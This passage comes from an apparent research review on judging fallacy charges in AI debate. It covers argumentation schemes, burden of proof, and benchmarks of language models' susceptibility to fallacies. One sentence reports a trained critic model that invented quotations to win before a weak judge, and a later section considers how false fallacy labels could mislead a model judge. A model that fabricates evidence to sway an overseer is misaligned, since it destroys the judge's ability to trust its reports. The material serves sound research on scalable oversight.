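| Answer in the debate | None. Experience with water systems does not cover the causes of illness. | Alice has given Mensah's field and evidence. |
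| Support lost | Most of what Lind's opinion added | None |

Bob's charge against the argument from Lind is legitimate, but it depends on exactly what Alice claimed. If she had said only that the filter removes bacteria, Lind would have been a suitable expert and the same charge would have failed. In her reply, Alice can cite Lind for the claim about bacteria and find other evidence that bacteria were making people ill.

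Bob's charge against Alice's appeal to Mensah is empty because it would apply to every expert on every subject. Bob is right that experts make mistakes, but Alice offered Mensah's conclusion as a good reason, not as proof. If she had said, "Mensah is an epidemiologist, so the matter is closed," Bob's reply would have been fair. He could also have made a legitimate charge by showing that Mensah had a financial stake in the filter, which would raise the trustworthiness question.

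A judge with no medical training could reach both verdicts, but would need some general knowledge to see that an engineer is not an expert on disease. The boundaries between fields aren't always so clear. If Alice had cited a microbiologist, the judge might have needed to hear more from both sides.

### Who has to answer

Suppose Bob drops the label and asks, "Is Mensah trustworthy?" Either Alice must show that Mensah is honest, or Bob must give a reason for doubt. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, describe a theory for each possibility. On the "shifting burden" theory, asking a critical question is enough to suspend the argument until its defender answers. On the "backup evidence" theory, the question has no effect until the questioner produces some evidence.

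Gordon and colleagues think that each theory is right about some questions. Their Carneades model, a computer program for evaluating arguments, named after an ancient Greek sceptic, turns critical questions into extra premises of the argument. It has three types of premise:

- An **ordinary premise** needs support from the start, unless the other side accepts it.
- An **assumption** stands until someone questions it, and then the arguer must support it.
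- An **exception** defeats the argument only if someone shows that it applies.

This is how they classify the questions about expert opinion.

| Question | Type | Who must produce evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Ordinary premise | Alice, even if nobody asks |
| Opinion | Ordinary premise | Alice, even if nobody asks |
| Expertise | Assumption | Alice, once Bob asks |
| Backup evidence | Assumption | Alice, once Bob asks |
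| Trustworthiness | Exception | Bob |
| Consistency | Exception | Bob |

They make trustworthiness an exception because it is easier to find one instance of dishonesty than to prove that there are none. If Alice had to prove Mensah's honesty whenever Bob questioned it, Bob could suspend any argument from an expert just by asking whether the expert is honest. The two assumptions differ from trustworthiness because it should be easy for Alice to say what Mensah's opinion rests on.

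The best classification depends on the setting, as Gordon and colleagues acknowledge. Walton's 2010 paper treats the field question as an assumption, so Alice could cite "Dr Mensah" without saying what kind of doctor Mensah is, and the argument would stand until Bob asked. In a debate before a judge who has never heard of Mensah, making the field an ordinary premise seems better. Alice would only have to add a couple of words, and the judge can't assess her argument without them.

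The debate's designer must also decide how much evidence is enough. Gordon and colleagues illustrate this with a murder trial. A defendant who claims self-defence must first produce some evidence of it, such as a witness who saw the victim attack with a knife. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must then persuade the jury that the killing was not self-defence. In a civil case about the same death, the defendant would have to persuade the court that it was self-defence.

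The weakest standard in the Carneades model requires only one argument whose premises hold. That would be risky in AI debate if the judge took a debater's word for the premises, because Bob could invent a scandal about Mensah. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic that invented quotations when it faced a weak judge. A safer standard would require Bob to rely on evidence that the judge can check or that Alice accepts.

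### Why Bob cannot keep asking forever

Even with these rules, Bob could follow every answer with another question. If Alice says that Mensah studied the cases, Bob can ask how carefully, and then how anyone knows. Godden and Walton consider when, if ever, a questioner has to stop.

Their solution is that Alice must answer a critical question once Bob has asked it, but she doesn't have to prove that her answer is good enough. If Bob thinks it isn't, he has to show why, and this will eventually require him to bring in something new. Alice's answer can be short. For example, if she has recommended a plan and Bob asks whether there are other ways to reach the same goal, she can say, "None that I can think of. Can you?" Bob then has to suggest one.

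In the filter debate, Bob might ask, "What is Mensah's opinion based on?" Alice replies, "Interviews with all 80 patients and tests of the water." If Bob then asks, "But how do we know the interviews were accurate?", he has given no reason to think they weren't. Alice can ignore the question, and the judge should not hold her silence against her. If Bob instead says that half the patients were too young to describe their symptoms, Alice needs to respond, because he has given a reason to doubt the interviews.

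Godden and Walton also distinguish a question that probes an argument from one that implies an objection. "Are there other explanations?" may be a request for information or a way of saying that there are. Someone who uses a question to object has made a claim and must defend it. A fallacy charge is also a claim, so Bob can't defend one by saying that he was only asking.

How Bob must support his claim seems to depend on the type of question. If the question is about an assumption, he may only need to point to a gap, as in "Alice never tells us what Mensah's opinion is based on," which the judge can check by rereading what she said. If it is about an exception, Bob needs evidence from outside Alice's argument.

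These rules matter most when turns are short. In 100 words, Bob can ask ten questions of ten words each, and Alice would need 200 words to answer them at 20 words each. But in the Carneades classification, only four of the six questions about an expert ever require Alice to produce evidence. Her sentence about Mensah dealt with three of those four in advance by giving Mensah's field, conclusion and evidence. Bob could still spread his questions over many arguments, so the judge may also need to hold him to the single line of dispute that Irving and colleagues recommended.

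The philosopher Robert Pinto would put more of the burden on Bob. He holds that critical questions help a critic look for evidence against an argument, but that asking one has no force of its own. Godden and Walton, who discuss his view, agree that this is true of many questions but not all. Under Pinto's rule, Bob would gain even less from empty charges, but Alice could leave out the basis of an expert's opinion and wait for Bob to prove that there was none. The mixed rule seems better because Bob might have no way to do that in a short debate.

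New information can always defeat a defeasible argument, so no conclusion reached this way is final. Godden and Walton therefore hold that a judge can settle the matter only relative to what has come up so far, which in a debate with a fixed number of turns is the transcript.

### Charges that do not fit a scheme

A judge can test some charges without identifying a scheme. To check a straw man charge, the judge compares the original argument with the opponent's version of it, and identifying the scheme of either adds nothing to that comparison. Walton does link the straw man fallacy to a scheme, argument from commitment, in which a debater reasons from a position that the other side has accepted.

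Walton connects twelve major fallacies with schemes and lists others that don't appear to fit any, including begging the question, equivocation (using a word in two senses) and red herrings (irrelevant distractions). Neither list includes false dilemma or appeal to nature.

A false dilemma presents two options as if there were no others. The closest scheme is probably argument from alternatives: either A or B is true, A isn't, so B is. Calvo Figueras and Agerri list two critical questions for this scheme, whether both could be true and whether A really is false. They leave out the obvious question of whether there is a third option. If Alice argues that the cause must have been the filter or the weather, and that the weather didn't change, a judge who used only the listed questions could miss the possibility that a contaminated food supplier closed.

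An appeal to nature treats something as good or safe because it is natural. Bob might say that the town's unfiltered spring water is natural and therefore safe. The nearest scheme may be argument from verbal classification, in which someone argues that something belongs in one category because it belongs in another. One of its critical questions is whether there is a proven connection between the two categories. This question works well here, since many natural things are dangerous, but a judge could ask how being natural makes water safe without knowing the name of any scheme.

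An argument may also fit more than one scheme in the catalogue. Alice's comparison of the two districts could be an argument from correlation to cause or an argument from analogy. The choice hardly matters here, because both sets of critical questions lead the judge to ask whether the districts differ in some important way. With other arguments, it could determine which weaknesses the judge looks for.

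Theorists disagree about how to divide arguments into schemes. According to Godden and Walton, Joel Katzav and Chris Reed classify arguments by the relation that is supposed to connect the premises to the conclusion, such as cause and effect or sameness of meaning. Pragma-dialectics, the Amsterdam theory, has only three basic schemes, for signs, comparisons and causes. Godden and Walton reply that there is no single correct system, because different systems serve different purposes. For debate, this suggests choosing one catalogue of schemes in advance, so that neither side can pick the one with the most convenient critical questions.

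After choosing a catalogue, the judge still has to match each argument to a scheme. Hinton and Wagemans point out that the 2008 book gives no method for doing this, although it lists 11 subtypes of appeal to popular opinion alone. Calvo Figueras and Agerri ran into this difficulty with 60 arguments from American election debates and the BBC radio programme *Moral Maze*. Earlier researchers had already assigned a scheme to each argument, and two annotators had to fill in the scheme's blanks, such as the name of the expert. They discarded nine arguments, or 15 per cent, because neither could see how the argument fitted its scheme.

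The two annotators' agreement score on a sample of 174 blanks was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. People may therefore find it fairly easy to apply a scheme once they accept that it fits, and harder to agree on which one fits. The evidence is indirect because these annotators did not choose the schemes themselves.

A deeper objection is that an argument can match a scheme perfectly and still give little reason to believe its conclusion. Lumer, in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, argues that many of the schemes are fallacious when judged by whether they lead to justified beliefs. If he is right, a judge should not credit an argument merely for having a recognised form. The procedure can still be used, because the judge uses schemes to find out what an accusation means, not to certify arguments as good. But satisfactory answers to the critical questions become weaker evidence that an argument is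 good.

The catalogue's questions are also incomplete. Calvo Figueras and Agerri had two language models, Llama 2 and Zephyr, write critical questions about the same debates. They matched the questions to particular arguments and kept 207 matches as valid. Only 52 of these had a counterpart among the catalogue's questions. Another 34 asked for a term to be defined, such as what counts as a "sufficient" surplus, and the catalogue had no questions of that kind for these arguments. This is a serious gap because jargon and ambiguity can both mislead a judge.

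Many of the models' questions were poor, and 46 of the 495 questions criticised claims that the speaker did not hold. Both models are now far out of date, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. Under Calvo Figueras and Agerri's test, a question is valid if its answer could make the argument less acceptable. A judge can still use this test when Bob raises a question that isn't on the list. In a trial, two annotators had an agreement score of 0.65, so judges who used the test would sometimes disagree about whether Alice had to answer Bob.

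## Whether language models can tell a fallacy from a sound argument of the same form

A judge that recognised only argumentation schemes could not tell the engineer's opinion about the illness from the epidemiologist's, because both are arguments from expert opinion. Researchers have begun to measure whether language models can recognise the defect in an argument as well as its scheme.

Researchers have tested whether fallacies persuade language models and whether models mistake sound arguments for fallacies, but in almost all of these tests no one accuses the argument of being fallacious.

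### When a fallacy changes a model's mind

*How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2023) describes LOGICOM, an early test in which one model tried to convince another of 200 claims on controversial subjects, such as whether declawing a cat should be illegal. In some debates the persuader argued normally, and in others a helper model rewrote its arguments to include fallacies. GPT-3.5 accepted 29 per cent of the claims after normal arguments and 37 per cent after fallacious ones. The figures for GPT-4 were 37 and 67 per cent.

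Payandeh and colleagues report that fallacies convinced the two models 41 and 69 per cent more often, although the averages above give about 28 and 81 per cent. To check that the fallacious helper wasn't simply improving the arguments, they also tried a helper that revised them honestly. GPT-4 accepted 28 per cent of claims only with the fallacious helper, and under 1 per cent only with the honest one.

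However, the claims had no agreed answers, so a model that changed its position had not necessarily made a mistake. The instructions also allowed the fallacious helper to use false information, so some of the effect may come from invented facts.

*Truth or Sophistry* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) instead used LoFa, a benchmark of 1,952 factual questions. One question is which element is the most abundant in the Earth's crust. The answer is oxygen, but a fallacious argument is that silicon must be the main element because sand is mostly silicon dioxide.

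Shen and colleagues first had the model answer a question unaided. If it was right, they told it a wrong answer without any argument, and dropped the question if the model accepted it. If the model didn't accept it, they gave it up to three arguments for the wrong answer, all containing the same type of fallacy, and repeated the question after each. They counted a model as resisting if it never switched to the wrong answer, even if it became unsure.

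The smallest version of Llama 3.1 resisted about 60 per cent of the time and the largest about 77 per cent. GPT-3.5 resisted about 66 per cent of the time, GPT-4 about 84 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 about 89 per cent. In 2023, GPT-4 had looked more gullible than GPT-3.5. The reversal suggests that GPT-4's readiness to agree about declawing cats did not reliably indicate how it handles facts.

Some fallacies misled the models much more often than others. The largest Llama model resisted circular reasoning 93 per cent of the time, straw men 57 per cent, and equivocation 29 per cent. GPT-4 resisted appeals to authority 39 per cent of the time on one of the four sets of questions, and 71 to 79 per cent of the time on the other three. On that difficult set, an instruction to reason step by step raised GPT-4's resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 percentage points, but did not raise its resistance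 to appeals to authority.

LoFa has its own problem with invented facts. A language model invented evidence for each wrong answer, and the models that wrote the fallacious arguments could use it. A model that changed its answer might therefore have done so because of the evidence rather than the fallacious reasoning. Presenting the same invented evidence in a well-reasoned argument would have distinguished between these explanations.

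The models are also old now, and they started each test with the right answer. A debate judge often doesn't have the answer, which may make the judge easier to mislead.

### When a model sees fallacies in ordinary sentences

*Socrates or Smartypants* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models for the opposite error, calling a sound sentence fallacious. It mixed 502 posts from a Reddit forum for joke science questions with 502 logically sound sentences from ordinary web pages. One post asked why meteors always land in craters, as if the craters had been there first. Every model caught almost all the fallacies but had a high false-positive rate.

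Missing almost no fallacies is only limited evidence of skill, since a model that called every sentence fallacious would miss none. One of the sound sentences was advice that beginners start with a flat board, and Claude 3.7, using its extended reasoning mode, objected that the rule was too general.

Models that reasoned before answering tended to give more false positives than those that didn't. Xu and colleagues suggest that they overanalysed the sentences, or assumed that a question about fallacies must involve one. In LoFa, reasoning made GPT-4 harder to persuade. Reasoning may have made these models more suspicious of whatever they read, which would explain both results, but this is only a guess because the two studies used different models and tasks. Such general suspicion would not help a debate judge tell true charges from false ones.

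Part of the trouble may be that people disagree about what a fallacy is. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) defines one as any argument whose premises do not guarantee its conclusion. By that definition, "Dr Mensah, the county epidemiologist, studied every case and concluded that the filter worked, so it did" is a fallacy, and so is most everyday reasoning. A model that flags the argument about the filter may be applying a strict definition correctly. Anyone who uses a model as a debate judge therefore has to tell it which definition to apply, or it may accept charges that an ordinary reader would find absurd.

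The test by Xu and colleagues shows that the models objected too readily. It can't show whether they could tell a good appeal to authority from a bad one, because few of the sound sentences from the web would have had the form of a fallacy.

### Building a sound twin for each fallacy

Ramon Ruiz-Dolz and John Lawrence tested this more directly in 2023. They wrote 14 arguments by hand, one sound and one fallacious for each of seven argumentation schemes. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) reports that both trained classifiers and general language models struggled to tell the sound arguments from the fallacious ones. Singh, Pathak and Singh then ran a much larger experiment based on the same idea.

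They first looked at what existing benchmarks count as sound. Their main example was CoCoLoFa, a dataset of 7,706 comments on news articles. Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024) recruited 143 people to write the comments with help from a language model. Some comments contain one of eight types of fallacy, and the rest are labeled "none".

Two annotators read 183 items labelled "none" from CoCoLoFa and three other benchmarks. Only three were valid arguments with the same form as one of the fallacies. Most of the others were unrelated kinds of argument, fragments, questions or off-topic remarks. A detector could do well on such material by flagging everything that looked like a fallacy, such as any appeal to authority or slippery slope, because these benchmarks rarely include good arguments of those kinds.

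This also affects how to read the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, which used comments from CoCoLoFa. Participants rated the logic of the sound comments well above that of the fallacious ones, but few of the sound comments are likely to have been valid arguments of the same form as the fallacious ones. The participants may have been better at spotting a suspicious pattern than at judging whether someone had used it properly.

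To fill the gap, Singh and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write two new arguments for each fallacious comment. One was a matched valid argument with the same topic, conclusion and approximate length. The other was a control on the same topic that used a different scheme, also meant to be sound. These invented versions from the filter debate show the idea:

| Version | Argument | A judge who sees only the pattern | A judge who checks for the defect |
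|---|---|---|---|
| Original fallacy | "A talk-show host says the filter reduced illness, so it did." | Appeal to authority | Appeal to authority |
| Matched valid argument | "The county epidemiologist studied the cases and says the filter reduced illness, so it did." | Appeal to authority | None |
| Wrong-scheme control | "Illness fell in 38 of 40 towns that installed the filter, so it usually works." | Hasty generalisation | None |

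Singh and colleagues had Gemini write new comments rather than editing the fallacious ones, for example by only replacing the talk-show host with an epidemiologist, because a detector might react to phrases left over from the original. A DeepSeek model then checked the results and rejected 128 of the matched arguments, nearly all because they had departed from the intended scheme. That left 655 matched arguments and 738 controls based on CoCoLoFa. These and a smaller set based on Reddit comments make up a public collection called Scheme Foils.

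### Recognising the pattern but not the defect

The main detector was ModernBERT, a small language model that Singh and colleagues trained on CoCoLoFa to label a comment as "none" or as one of eight fallacies. It wrongly flagged 16.6 per cent of CoCoLoFa's sound comments as fallacious, but 58.9 per cent of the matched valid arguments. When they trained and tested it on Reddit comments instead, the rates were 5.7 and 62.0 per cent.

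These rates alone don't rule out that the classifier was reacting to something odd about machine-written arguments. The wrong-scheme controls address this, because the same model wrote them in much the same way. If the writing style were the problem, the classifier should have confused both sets with the original fallacy about equally often.

The classifier gave the original fallacy's label to the matched arguments 40.9 percentage points more often than to the controls. It labelled 85.9 per cent of the controls with the fallacy that corresponds to the scheme they really used, and only 0.4 per cent with the original one. In the table's examples, this means it called the epidemiologist's opinion an appeal to authority and the survey of 40 towns a hasty generalisation. The classifier had evidently learned to recognise schemes very well, but had learned much less about whether an argument uses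 its scheme properly.

A small check on human-written arguments supports the same conclusion. Annotators confirmed 13 matched valid arguments in the existing benchmarks, including some that the researchers had searched for. The classifier flagged 7 of these, compared with 21 of 110 sound arguments of other kinds and 5 of 85 items that weren't arguments. Because there were only 13 matched arguments, the true rate for them could be anywhere from about 29 to 77 per cent.

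These results depend on the matched arguments being sound, a judgement made by two language models. Three student volunteers therefore checked a sample of 72, and the majority called 67 of them valid. The classifier still flagged 30 of the 53 confirmed arguments that came from CoCoLoFa (56.6 per cent), so unsound arguments in the collection can explain very little of the gap.

The volunteers had the scheme and its critical question in front of them, so they were better prepared than an ordinary reader. They confirmed only 78 per cent of the arguments from authority and 67 per cent of the generalisations, although these figures come from about nine arguments of each type. A reader could reasonably doubt some of the arguments the collection treats as sound.

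The controls were less reliable, since a separate group of volunteers confirmed only 31 of 40 as valid. The classifier was therefore probably right to flag some of them. This has little effect on the comparison of labels, because even a bad generalisation from a survey isn't an appeal to authority.

The effect was smallest for appeals to nature and false dilemmas, with gaps of 10.7 and 19.4 points. These are also two of the types that fit Walton's schemes least well. For appeals to nature, Singh and colleagues suspect that the word "natural" may itself prompt models to apply the label.

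They also warn against treating 58.9 per cent as the error rate to expect in practice, because different instructions to Gemini would have produced easier or harder arguments. The comparison of labels is more reliable, since changes to the writing process would affect both sets.

### Asking for a type changes the result

A classifier trained on CoCoLoFa may have learned the dataset's blind spot, so Singh and colleagues repeated the test on three general language models in August 2026. The instructions listed the eight fallacies and asked for only a label, or "none" if the argument contained no fallacy, so the models could not reason before answering.

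The table shows how often each detector flagged the two sets of sound arguments. The last column comes from a second run, in which the only question was whether the argument committed a logical fallacy. A negative number means the model flagged the matched arguments less often than the benchmark's own sound comments.

| Detector | Benchmark's sound comments flagged (%) | Matched valid arguments flagged (%) | Gap with yes/no question (points) |
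|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 16.6 | 58.9 | Not applicable |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1 | 37.6 | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9 | 66.6 | −33.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5 | 33.0 | −25.6 |

When they had to choose a label, the two Claude models flagged the matched arguments about 13 points more often than the controls, a much smaller gap than the trained classifier's. Qwen showed no real gap. But all three gave the original fallacy's label to matched arguments more often than to controls, by 31.0 points for Sonnet, 45.6 for Haiku and 25.5 for Qwen. So when they objected to a sound argument, they too tended to name the fallacy whose form it shared.

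The yes/no question reversed the result. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the model no longer having to name a type of fallacy. When the model has to pick from a list, it labels a rambling opinion "none" if none of the eight labels fits, however poor the opinion is. With a yes/no question, it can object to any weakness. The matched arguments may then have fared better because Gemini had instructions to make them sound, whereas nobody had checked the benchmark's comments for soundness.

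This result is fairly encouraging for model judges. When the models did not have to name a fallacy, sound arguments that followed a fallacy's pattern were no longer at a disadvantage. The result also gives some support to crossing out the name of a fallacy before weighing the charge.

The gaps do not show how often the models were wrong, though. Haiku's gap of −33.2 points could mean that it flagged 10 per cent of the matched arguments and 43 per cent of the comments, or 50 and 83 per cent. A judge also needs to recognise fallacious arguments, and a model that always answered "no" would have no false positives but would miss every fallacy. Measuring how well these models tell fallacies from sound arguments would require comparing how often they flag the matched arguments with how often they flag the original fallacies.

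Sonnet, the most capable model in the test, flagged fewer matched arguments than the other Claude model. Singh and colleagues think the problem shrinks as models improve. That seems plausible, but three models are too few to establish it, and all three had to answer without thinking first.

### Sound arguments chosen for their resemblance to fallacies

Touché, a long-running series of competitions in analysing arguments by computer, provides both error rates for many systems. *Overview of Touché 2026* (2026) lists fallacy detection among that year's new tasks. The organisers used Reddit comments. Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026) explains that they chose each sound argument because its reasoning resembled one of eight fallacies. One example is a proper appeal to authority, which a poor system would mistake for a fallacious one.

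The table converts some of the official scores from Touché (2026) into the share of fallacies and the share of sound arguments that each system flagged. The gap between the two shares measures how well the system distinguished fallacies from sound arguments.

| System | Fallacies flagged (%) | Sound arguments flagged (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-ranked system | 78.3 | 16.9 | 61.4 |
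| Gemma 4 31B | 65.2 | 17.8 | 47.4 |
| Organisers' "courtroom" system | 73.9 | 33.1 | 40.8 |
| Organisers' baseline language model | 77.4 | 77.1 | 0.3 |

The baseline model flagged over three quarters of the fallacies, but it flagged sound arguments just as often, so it could not tell the two apart. The best system did far better, which shows that current methods can separate many fallacies from similar-looking sound arguments. The scores imply a test set of only about 230 arguments, so differences of a few points between systems mean little.

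Helwe and colleagues report that the original annotators of these Reddit comments had an agreement score of only about 0.5. Some of a system's apparent mistakes may therefore be reasonable disagreements, and no system could be expected to score 100 per cent.

Singh and colleagues also ran their trained classifier on Touché's 473 sound arguments. It flagged 26.2 per cent of them as fallacious, compared with 16.3 per cent of an ordinary set of sound Reddit comments and 42.9 per cent of their own matched arguments from Reddit. A test is evidently harder when its sound arguments are chosen to resemble fallacies, and harder still when each is written to match a particular fallacy.

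When the classifier flagged a Touché argument, it named the fallacy that the argument was supposed to resemble only 15.1 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing among eight labels. This result fits their theory less well. Either the organisers used "resembles" loosely, or the classifier's mistakes on these comments had little to do with recognising a scheme. The evidence that detectors mistake an argument's form for a fallacy is therefore strongest for arguments written to fit a scheme closely.

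Touché also offered a second version of every argument, rewritten by a person or machine that knew the correct answer. In one original, a commenter complains about two unreliable Hondas and calls the brand overrated. In the rewrite, the commenter says that every Honda ever made is the same and that two cars are all the proof anyone needs. Such changes made the fallacies easy to tell from the sound arguments. On the rewritten versions, the best system flagged 96.5 per cent of the fallacies and only 5.1 per cent of the sound arguments. A simple program that looked only at which words appeared achieved a gap of about 75 percentage points between these two rates, larger than any system achieved on the originals.

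The rewriting had a different effect on the classifier that Singh and colleagues trained on CoCoLoFa, which flagged 36.6 per cent of the sound arguments afterwards, up from 26.2 per cent. The researchers regard this as a flaw in the data, but it suggests that in debate, a restatement that draws attention to an argument's pattern may make a sound argument look worse. An accuser can also restate the opponent's argument, and has a motive to do it unfairly.

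### What an accuser might add

If a model judge can recognise an argument's scheme but not whether the argument is defective, Bob's most effective false charge is one whose label matches the scheme Alice used. Suppose Alice cites Dr Mensah's study of the patients. She is appealing to an authority, so if Bob charges her with "appeal to authority", a judge that checks only the scheme will side with him. A charge of "slippery slope" would probably fail, because the detectors seldom gave an argument a label whose pattern it lacked.

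Bob's label might also make the judge less accurate. A judge who reads "appeal to authority" has a ready-made answer to the question of what type of fallacy this is, and the Claude models did comparatively badly on matched arguments when they had to answer that question. But the models chose from a list of eight labels, and none of the experiments on Scheme Foils included an accuser. The effect of an opponent's label is therefore inferred, and it could be small.

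It might be, because a debate judge can usually reason before deciding, and Alice can reply that Mensah examined the cases. The judge might also distrust Bob because he wants to win. But Bob can add an explanation that sounds good, whereas these tests used only bare labels.

The organisers' courtroom system at Touché is the closest example of a language model acting as an accuser. The programme of Touché (2026) lists the paper on it as *The Court of Fallacies* and describes its method as adversarial advocacy by language models. The system flagged a third of the sound arguments as fallacious. Its score reflects the advocates and the judge together, so it can't show whether an accusation made the verdicts better or worse. Testing that would require the same judge to rule on the same arguments with and without the accusation.

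Suppose a judge accepts 80 per cent of true fallacy charges (an invented figure) and accepts false ones as often as Claude Sonnet 5 flagged sound arguments when it had to choose a label. On the benchmark's own sound comments, that rate was 24.1 per cent, so a debater making a true charge would be 55.9 percentage points more likely to win than one making a false charge. On matched valid arguments, the rate was 37.6 per cent, and the advantage would fall to 42.4 points. Debaters in training would meet more matched arguments than the benchmark suggests, because a critic looking for something to call a fallacy will pick arguments that resemble one.

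## Whether critical questions improve judgement

Critical questions are useful to a debate judge only if they lead to better verdicts. A direct test would have people or models judge sound and fallacious arguments, with and without the questions, and count how many sound arguments they reject and how many fallacious ones they accept. Researchers have mostly measured other things, such as how well students write, how accurately a model names a fallacy, or how well it defends its own opinion. None of the studies below involved a judge ruling on a fallacy charge in a debate.

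### Students who learn to question arguments

Nussbaum, Dove and colleagues (2018), in *Using Critical Questions to Evaluate Written and Oral Arguments*, gave critical questions to one group of students in an undergraduate seminar but not to a control group. Over time, the students with the questions included more refutations related to those questions. They still did this in an in-class essay, without the questions in front of them, so they had apparently learned to ask the questions themselves. The effect did not carry over to a course paper on whistleblowing, although the group mentioned moral principles more explicitly there.

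These results are about students' writing. More refutations would mean better judgement only if the students refuted the arguments that deserved it, and we can't tell whether they did from the number of refutations.

Nussbaum and Edwards (2011) and Song and Ferretti (2013) had also studied how to teach students such strategies. *Exploring the Effect of a Scaffolding Design on Students’ Argument Critique Skills* (Song, Chao and Attali, 2020) cites both as signs that such teaching can help students see an argument's strengths and weaknesses. Song and Ferretti's evidence came from college students' essays, so it too concerns writing.

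Song and colleagues tested whether practice at spotting reasoning errors helps younger pupils criticise a bad argument. They had 472 American pupils, mostly aged 12 to 14, write critiques of two letters full of fallacies. One letter opposed a ban on advertising to children, and the other favoured paying pupils for good grades. Before the first critique, about two thirds of the pupils answered seven multiple-choice questions. They had to choose the correct explanation of the error in a short argument in five of them, and the words that would complete a critique in the other two. Some of these pupils then learned the right answers.

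The table shows the average score for the first critique, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Letter | No practice | Practice | Practice and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 1.38 | 2.00 | 1.88 |
| Cash for grades | 1.27 | 1.35 | 1.45 |

Practice without the answers improved critiques of the advertising letter by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but made no significant difference to critiques of the other letter. The pupils then critiqued the letter they had not yet seen, with no further practice. The groups did about equally well, so what they had learned did not carry over to a new topic.

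Song and colleagues suggest that the practice items suited the advertising letter better because both contained a variety of errors. The letter about grades relied mainly on *post hoc* reasoning, so pupils had to think of other things that might have improved the grades. One of Walton's critical questions is whether some third factor could explain both events. The practice items did not teach pupils to ask this question, and Song and colleagues left that for future research.

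Some pupils could tell that something was wrong but could not say what. One objected that advertising "may or may not bring families together", but did not explain that the letter had generalised from a single example. By asking whether the example was typical, the pupil would have seen what to explain. A debater who alleges a fallacy without saying how the argument commits it leaves out the same kind of explanation.

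### Chatbots that teach people about fallacies

In their 2024 paper, Calvo Figueras and Agerri describe a chatbot that comes closer to testing judgement. Elena Musi and colleagues built it around 1,500 fact-checked news items. It exposed people to critical questions during a game, and its users became better overall at identifying fallacious arguments. A debate judge needs that skill, but must also recognise when an argument is sound.

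Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, built a more elaborate tutor called LFTutor, which argues with a learner who thinks a fallacious passage is sound. In one example, the passage's argument is that a candidate is unsuitable because a friend was involved in scandals. The learner replies that a bad friend must have influenced the candidate, and the tutor asks for a case in which the friend's actions harmed the candidate's performance.

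LFTutor chooses each response in four steps:

1. It compares the learner's latest reply with a running list of the points in dispute.
2. It works out what the reply lacks, such as evidence or an assumption connecting the evidence to the claim.
3. It chooses one way to respond: explain the flaw, ask for evidence, challenge an assumption, or refute the argument.
4. It has a language model check that the response does what it was supposed to do.

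Twenty people argued with LFTutor and with an ordinary model playing a tutor, for five to ten rounds each. They rated LFTutor 4.15 out of 5 for helpfulness and the ordinary tutor 3.35, a statistically significant difference. One of the largest differences was in asking the learner for evidence, where LFTutor scored 4.20 and the ordinary tutor 2.65.

These ratings show that people preferred LFTutor, but they don't show whether people judged arguments better afterwards. Shi and colleagues also chose passages that people had voted logically valid, told the tutor to convince learners otherwise, and counted it as a fault if the tutor changed its position. A tutor that met these standards would have argued against a learner's defence of a passage even when the defence was right. Training debate judges this way might teach them to accept fallacy charges too readily.

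### Questions in a model's instructions

Jeong, Jang and Park (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, added questions to prompts that asked models to name the fallacy in a text, such as "Annie must like Starbucks because all girls like Starbucks." A language model first wrote a counterargument to the text, explained the text's reasoning and stated the text's goal. It then turned each of these into a question about the text. The classifying model considered each question separately, and Jeong and colleagues ranked the questions by how confident it was in its answer. The model then classified the text, given all three questions and their ranking.

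The table gives the percentage of texts that two models classified correctly.

| Dataset | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with questions | Llama 3 8B alone | Llama 3 8B with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News propaganda | 32 | 40 | 13 | 22 |
| General dialogue | 60 | 84 | 21 | 30 |
| Educational examples | 40 | 49 | 25 | 38 |
| COVID-19 | 36 | 86 | 7 | 36 |
| Climate news | 18 | 78 | 14 | 33 |

The improvement is large on some datasets, but the COVID-19 figures are less reliable because that test probably had only 14 texts. The figures all match fractions of 14, which would mean GPT-4 went from 5 correct answers to 12. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step, or giving it definitions of the fallacies, changed its accuracy by at most 7 points on any dataset, so the critical questions probably did more than prompt it to think.

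Questions based on an explanation of the reasoning generally helped most, and questions based on a counterargument helped least, although counterarguments did better on some simpler fallacies, including appeals to popularity and straw men. An opponent in a debate mainly supplies counterarguments, but a judge may gain more from working out how an argument is supposed to work than from hearing the other side of the issue.

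However, the questions Jeong and colleagues used were only loosely related to Walton's. For the text about Annie, one question asked what it revealed about the speaker's attitude towards girls, whereas a critical question would have asked whether all girls like Starbucks. The experiment is good evidence that extra context can help a model classify fallacies, but weaker evidence that critical questions in particular can.

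Naming a fallacy also differs from judging whether an argument is sound. Four of the five datasets included texts with no fallacy, but the overall accuracies don't show how often a model reported a fallacy in those texts. Singh and colleagues found that models can treat sound arguments quite differently when asked to choose a type of fallacy than when asked only whether there is one.

### Whether models can write useful questions

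A judge could also have a model write critical questions for each new argument. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025) built a test of this task in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, using 220 passages of real argument, mostly from political debates and online discussions of airline policy. They collected nearly 5,000 questions, some from Walton's templates and some from a language model. Journalists and fact-checkers who specialised in misinformation then sorted them into three groups.

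Suppose Alice says, "Dr Mensah, the county epidemiologist, says the filter reduced the illness." These invented questions show the difference:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | The answer could challenge an argument in the passage. | "Did Dr Mensah study the cases in this town?" |
| Unhelpful | The question is valid, but the answer is unlikely to challenge anything. | "Can an epidemiologist know about illness?" |
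| Invalid | The question cannot challenge the passage's arguments. | "What does Dr Mensah say about the filter?" |

The experts called 61 per cent of the questions useful. Their agreement score was only 0.54, so even trained people often disagreed about which questions were useful.

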